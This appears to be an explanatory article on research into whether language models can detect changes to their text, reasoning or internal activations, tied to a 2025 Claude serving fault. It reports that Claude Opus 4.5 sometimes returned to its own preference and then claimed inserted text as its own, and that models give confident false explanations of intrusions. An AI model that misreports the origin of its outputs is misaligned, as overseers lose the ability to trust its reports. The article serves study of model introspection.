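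When asked a plain question that it had to answer without reasoning first, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where they were. It never disowned an unaltered answer. With the strongest prompting the researchers tried, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

The model also sometimes returned to its own preference despite the inserted text, then claimed that all the text was its own. This happened in 25% of trials with altered reasoning and 28% of those with a false earlier answer. Similarly, a Claude model in August 2025 could have corrected an error caused by a fault without any sign that it recognised that the error was not its own.

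The models did not avoid false alarms on every kind of text. Wang and colleagues showed models long records of programming work and asked who had written them. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always answered "not me", even for most of its own successful work. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim successful work than failed work. Opus 4.5 sometimes relied on hidden formatting tags to answer, which the testing software had added by accident.

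As with Claude's confessions, a user who treated "not me" as a sign of a serving fault would need to know how often the model says it in the same kind of conversation when there is no fault.

In the study, a mismatch in style mainly affected whether the models called text foreign, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether they returned to their own view. This suggests that Claude would have been more likely to flag a Thai greeting in English prose, which is an extreme mismatch in style, than "mug" in place of "cup", which doesn't change the style.

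### Edited reasoning

Models can also check text they wrote while working through a problem. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026), four open models solved questions in science, mathematics and other subjects. The researchers altered half of the written reasoning, so a model that guessed would be right 50% of the time.

Even when warned that someone might have changed their reasoning, the models usually did only slightly better than guessing. Often the difference was too small to rule out chance, even in many of the tests where the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance. Napa and colleagues cite earlier, informal work with a similar result. The two open models in that work rarely flagged edits, but were more likely to notice those that contradicted their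 instructions or affected a decision.

In another test, the researchers told the models how a single step had changed and asked them to find it. The results varied greatly with the type of change.

| Change to one step | Correctly located | Closest fault of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant step inserted | 42.5% to 89.5% | Output corruption, when the token clearly does not fit |
| Step paraphrased | Low single digits | Compiler fault, when the second choice also fits |
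| Step deleted | Low single digits | None |

These rates come from the question set that covers the widest range of subjects. The comparison in the last column is loose, because a reasoning step is much longer than a token. But it fits the other experiments, where models were better at spotting conspicuous intrusions than plausible changes. When the researchers inserted a step that was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the previous one, the detection rate fell well below 50%.

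The models were also about as good at detecting changes in other models' reasoning as in their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were recognising odd reasoning in general and had no special knowledge of how they themselves reason. In Lindsey's experiment, by contrast, Claude's answer seemed to depend on its own earlier activations. The difference may come from the models or the tasks. Napa and colleagues could not test the leading commercial models because their providers do not let outsiders prefill the reasoning.

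### Noticing a fault and naming its cause

How often a model names the cause depends heavily on how much the question reveals. Wang and colleagues asked whether someone had inserted text, and Napa and colleagues warned of possible changes, so the models only had to confirm or deny a cause the researchers had supplied. Cetoli gave no such hint, and almost no reply identified the substitution. Most people who used Claude in August 2025 could not have given it a hint either, because they did not know about the faults.

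The experiments suggest that models sometimes notice that a word or passage in their output does not belong there, especially if it is conspicuous or someone asks about it. They rarely work out why it is there, and they may confidently give a false explanation. If a user had pointed to a Thai greeting in an English answer and asked whether Claude had meant to write it, "no" would have been a believable reply, but Claude would have had to guess where the greeting came from.

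## Experiments that alter a model's internal computation

Misrouting in August 2025 did not change the text users sent to Sonnet 4, so the model could have reported the fault accurately only by drawing on its activations. Researchers can test whether models can do this by altering the activations directly, leaving the text alone, and asking the model whether anything has changed.

### Injecting a concept

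The best-known method is concept injection, which Lindsey also used on the same nine Claude models for the main test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He first had to find the activation pattern for a concept such as "bread". He gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer just before the answer. Then he subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern specific to bread:

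v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

Next he started a different conversation and added the pattern to the activations at the same layer:

h′ = h + s × v

Here h is the normal activations and s is the strength of the injection. Researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. This rule matters because injecting the concept of bread makes a model more likely to talk about bread even if it hasn't detected the injection.

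Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting, with a strength of 2 and the injection about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Opus 4 did about as well, and the others generally did worse, including Sonnet 4, the only model affected by the routing error. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect a thought. (A true false-alarm rate of up to about 3% would still be compatible with that result.)

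Opus 4.1 was best at recognising patterns for abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random patterns had to be much stronger before it noticed any, and even then it noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials. A misconfigured server would be unlikely to produce the pattern for an abstract noun, so the results for random patterns are probably the better guide to whether Claude would notice a fault.

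The wording of the question mattered even more. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without mentioning injections. It answered yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers under injection suggested it had recognised the injected concept as an intrusion.

This is close to what a user might have asked in August 2025. Suppose the same rates applied to misrouting, and that 16% of requests were misrouted, as in the worst hour. A "yes" would then raise the probability of a fault to:

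(0.16 × 0.42) / (0.16 × 0.42 + 0.84 × 0.20) ≈ 0.29

With the full explanation, a 20% detection rate and a 3% false-alarm rate, the result would be 56%. But a user who could give that explanation would already suspect a particular kind of fault.

Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". He used few prompts, and the injected patterns may have carried meanings he did not intend. The injections put the models in a situation they had never encountered in training. Even in successful trials, he could verify only that the model had detected an injection and named the right concept. For example, Opus 4.1 may have made up its remark that an injected thought felt "overly intense".

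### The push towards "yes"

An injection could also make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked for this by asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and the injections did not produce more yeses. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in *Detecting the Disturbance* on a much smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and there the injections did produce more yeses.

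They measured how strongly the model leaned towards "YES":

L = ln(P(YES) / P(NO))

Without an injection, L was −3.96 when the researchers asked about an injected thought, so "NO" was about 52 times as likely as "YES". The strongest injection at the first layer raised L by 3.19. After correcting for the model's initial preference for "NO", they could have credited it with 97.3% accuracy. But the same injection raised L by 3.22 when they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999, so the apparent detection was a general push towards "yes".

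Hahami and colleagues then asked questions that the model could not answer correctly from this push alone. They showed the model ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which one. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They kept the sentences the same and moved the injection through all ten positions, so the model could not have relied on the sentences' content or order. In another test, they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, and the model picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

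The model needed no training or examples for either task, but it succeeded only when the injection was in the early layers. The question also stated that one of the ten sentences contained an injection, and the model could compare that sentence with the other nine.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald tested two of the largest open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They found little sign that injecting thoughts made the models answer "yes" to questions in general, but it did lead to false claims when the questions resembled the one about injected thoughts. During injections at one layer, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B said in 29% of cases that it felt as if it had hands. In 16.3% of its coherent answers, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

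At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Its reports about itself clearly exceeded those in all the controls only at some layers, and averaged 54% at the best layer. Lederman and Mahowald take this as evidence that the detection is real, though sensitive and dependent on the prompt. By the same reasoning, if a faulty server made Claude report a problem more often, someone would need to check whether it also made Claude agree with false claims.

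### Random noise

Fornasiere and colleagues tested two kinds of random disturbance, dropout and Gaussian noise. These are closer to a numerical fault, which would not usually push activations towards a meaningful concept. Dropout sets some activations to zero at random and enlarges the others to compensate. A dropout rate of 25% might turn the activations (2, −1, 4, 3) into (2.67, −1.33, 0, 4). Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to each activation, which might give (2.1, −1.2, 4.0, 2.9).

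The researchers disturbed every layer while the model processed one of two sentences, then asked the model which sentence had been disturbed. At suitable disturbance strengths, all eight open models were right at least about 80% of the time, and most were always right. To check that the models were not just biased toward choosing the disturbed sentence, they also asked ordinary questions, such as which sentence was about animals. The models answered these correctly until the disturbance became too strong.

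For the remaining tests, the researchers used only disturbances strong enough for a model to begin locating them but too weak to make it begin failing the ordinary questions. This makes the results easier to interpret but leaves out weak disturbances. The lower limit for dropout ranged from 1.2% in the most sensitive model to 36% in the least sensitive. So a fault can change a model's activations and still be too weak to affect its answer about them.

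When given only one sentence and a yes-or-no question, most models reported the strongest usable dropout at least 66% of the time and the strongest noise at least 96% of the time. A push towards "yes" cannot explain this result, because no model said yes more than about 17% of the time when the researchers disturbed an English sentence and asked whether it was in French.

Only two of the eight models showed a clear ability to name the type of disturbance without examples, and even their answers depended on how the options were worded. Given the options "dropout" and "noise", Qwen3-32B nearly always chose "dropout", so it recognised noise in only 4.4% of trials at the weakest level and 14.5% at the strongest. When the researchers renamed the options "masking" and "jitter", it correctly identified noise up to 86.7% of the time. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate",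 produced the same pattern. Most of the other models could learn the difference from a few labelled examples in the prompt.

Olmo 3.1 32B could usually locate the disturbed sentence but rarely said yes when there was only one. The researchers traced this to a later stage of training, which made the model less willing to say yes when uncertain but did not reduce its sensitivity to the disturbance. A model may therefore say no out of caution even when its activations contain a usable trace of the disturbance.

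### Masked introspection

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found no such ability in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. Each model received an ordinary benchmark question while a program altered one part of its computation, for instance by setting it to zero, scaling it or adding noise. The model then had to say whether its computation had changed. Matching "sham" runs used the same questions without any alteration.

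Ferrara added two more controls. The first used random disturbances that harmed the output about as much as the original alteration, to test whether a model detected that particular change or only general damage. In the second, an unaltered copy of the model received the visible text and answered the same questions. If the copy did equally well, the altered model might also have inferred its answers from the text.

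None of the models did better than chance at telling altered runs from sham runs. Ferrara measured the probability that an altered run gets a higher detection score than a sham run, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the result was 0.5007, and a statistical test put any advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points.

The test could detect a successful report. Ferrara trained a version of one model to report alterations, and it correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, even though the alterations were new to it. The untrained models also had the necessary information. In the two models Ferrara studied most closely, a simple classifier detected the alteration from the activations 95.8% and 75.0% of the time.

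Qwen2.5-7B's confidence ratings reflected some of this information. The model gave the same yes-or-no answer in every usable trial, so the answer alone could not reveal an alteration, but its confidence was usually lower after one. By Ferrara's measure, its confidence separated altered runs from sham runs with a score of 0.647.

The pooled score comes from two models, each with about 7 billion parameters. In the test that covered all eight models, each saw only two questions from each of twelve benchmarks. The control for general damage worked as intended for only one model. That would be a serious weakness if Ferrara had claimed a positive result, but it matters less here because the models could not even tell altered runs from sham runs.

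Ferrara's results do not necessarily contradict those of Fornasiere and colleagues. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed every layer at strengths they knew the models could respond to, while Ferrara altered one component at a time. The two studies also used mostly different models, and several of Fornasiere's were larger. Still, Ferrara's result shows that a model cannot always report a change that a classifier can find in its activations.

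### Noticing something unusual without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect an injection without access to its content. When Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases, or 75%. "Apple" was also the most common wrong guess for Llama 3.1 405B. If the models had partly recognised the injected concepts, their wrong guesses should have been related to those concepts. Instead, Qwen seems to have used a default word, since it also gives "apple" a probability of 97% when simply asked to name a word.

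An experiment with prefilled text supports this view. The researchers made the model say "Bread" instead of "Ok" before asking about the injection. This improved its naming of the concept by up to 18 percentage points, but its detection of the injection by at most 11. A model could likewise notice that a server fault had altered its activations, but attribute the change to a familiar, wrong cause.

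*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Uzay Macar and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage process by which Google's Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. Many internal features, called "evidence carriers", each respond weakly to certain unusual activations. Together, they suppress a smaller group of "gate" features. If their combined response is too weak, the gate features stay active and make the model deny the injection.

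The researchers tested this account by changing the gates' activity. When they reset the leading gates during an injection to their level without one, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, as expected if the model can report an injection only when the gates are suppressed. When they copied the gates' activity from an injected run into a normal one, the model falsely reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. The features most involved in naming the concept were largely in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's distinction.

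Before its training as an assistant, Gemma said yes about equally often with and without an injection. Across Olmo models saved at successive stages of training, the ability to tell the two cases apart first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Fornasiere found, however, that an Olmo model could already locate a disturbed sentence before such training. The ability to locate the sentence therefore seems to develop earlier than the ability to answer yes or no reliably.

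Training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the activation pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that training to refuse also teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. They also trained a small constant adjustment to the activations, which raised detection of concepts absent from the training by about 75 percentage points without causing any false alarms.

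Ferrara summarises a more basic objection from *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, who argue that models cannot reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a manipulation of their input. On this view, a model may notice something unusual without recognising that it is in its own processing. A strange prompt could then produce the same report as a faulty server.

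Some other experiments count against a strong form of this objection. In Lederman and Mahowald's control trials, the out-of-place word "Bread" was plainly visible in the text but caused no false reports of an injection. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could often copy a sentence correctly and also name the unrelated concept he had injected while they read it. But the questions in these experiments directed the models to their internal states. Lederman and Mahowald asked about an injected thought, and Lindsey asked what word the model was thinking about. A user's vague question about unusual behaviour gives a model much less help in telling its internal states apart from the text.

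### Asking a compressed model about itself

Izawa and colleagues applied compression to four open models. This came closer to a real change in how a model is served, because it affected the whole conversation, including the question and the answer.

They asked the models three questions, each in 240 wordings: whether the model had been modified in any way, whether its weights were compressed, and whether it used 16, 8 or 4 bits per weight. In some versions, they told the model that there was a 50% chance it had been modified. With 8-bit weights, the models answered much as they did with the original 16-bit weights. With 4-bit weights, Qwen3-8B more often answered that it was compressed, but the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B barely changed on average. Results also varied so much between compression methods that the researchers saw no consistent sign that the models recognized the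 compression.

Even large losses in ability did not help the models recognize compression. The simplest 4-bit method cut Qwen3-32B's score on a demanding knowledge test from 69.1% to 25.8%, but the model's average answers about compression stayed largely the same across all methods. Showing the models one of their own answers before asking did not help either.

Training helped, but only with familiar kinds of compression. Izawa and colleagues trained one small set of additional weights for the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a model. All three versions received identical text, so the model could find the right answer only from differences in its activations. Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and eventually reached 100%.

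When the model was then compressed by a different method, its 8-bit version always reported having 16-bit weights. Even changing how many weights shared a scaling factor made accuracy fall steeply. Training on two compression methods did not fix this; the model had learned to recognise particular traces rather than compression in general.

Other trained models have generalised better, but only to new examples of the same kind of alteration. Ferrara's model recognised new directions of change, and Macar and colleagues cite a model by Rivera and Africa that detected up to 95.5% of injections of unfamiliar concepts. This suggests that Anthropic could train Claude to report a known server misconfiguration, but an engineer with enough examples for the training would already know about the fault and could check the server's settings instead. Izawa and colleagues suggest having a model memorise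 its normal internal state and report any departure from it. This method might detect unknown faults, but they have not tested it.

### From planted changes to a misconfigured server

None of these experiments tested a real serving fault on a leading commercial model. The table compares their conditions with those of the routing error.

| Case | What changed | How much of the conversation it affected | What the question gave away |
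|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey's main test | Activations at one layer, towards one concept | The question and the answer | That researchers might inject a thought |
| Hahami's ten sentences | Activations at one layer, towards one concept | One sentence | That one sentence contained an injection |
| Fornasiere's single sentence | Activations in every layer, at random | One sentence | That a disturbance was possible |
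| Ferrara's test | One internal component | The benchmark question, and sometimes the question about the change | That the computation might have changed |
| Izawa's test | Compressed weights | Everything | That compression or another modification was possible |
| Routing error of 2025 | Unknown, perhaps the scale of word positions | Everything | Usually nothing |

The routing error most resembles compression, because it probably affected the whole conversation and did not push the activations towards a particular concept. But its effect on the activations could have been larger or smaller than compression's, so results from compressed models do not show how often Sonnet 4 would detect the error.

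Four of the studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, so differences between models matter less when comparing their results. The model could identify which of ten sentences had an injected concept and which of two was noisy. But it did worse than most models when Fornasiere's group asked about a single sentence, did no better than chance in Ferrara's test, and did not recognise its own compression. In these tests, it did well only when it could compare altered text with unaltered text. A misrouted Claude had no correctly routed run of the same conversation to compare with.

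Claude might do better than these open models, since Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the strongest in Lindsey's tests and newer models may have improved. But detecting injected concepts more often would not prove that a model can recognise a server problem. Izawa's trained models, for example, recognised one type of compression but missed another.

Researchers could test this more directly by giving an open model the same short conversations with its normal position scale and with the scale stretched by a factor of 4, each time asking whether anything is wrong with its processing. If the model said yes 5% of the time normally and 10% of the time with the stretched scale, they would need about 430 conversations per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also ask unrelated questions to which the answer is no, since stretching the scale might make the model say yes more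 often to any question. Anthropic could run the same test on Claude by sending identical conversations to its standard and long-context servers.
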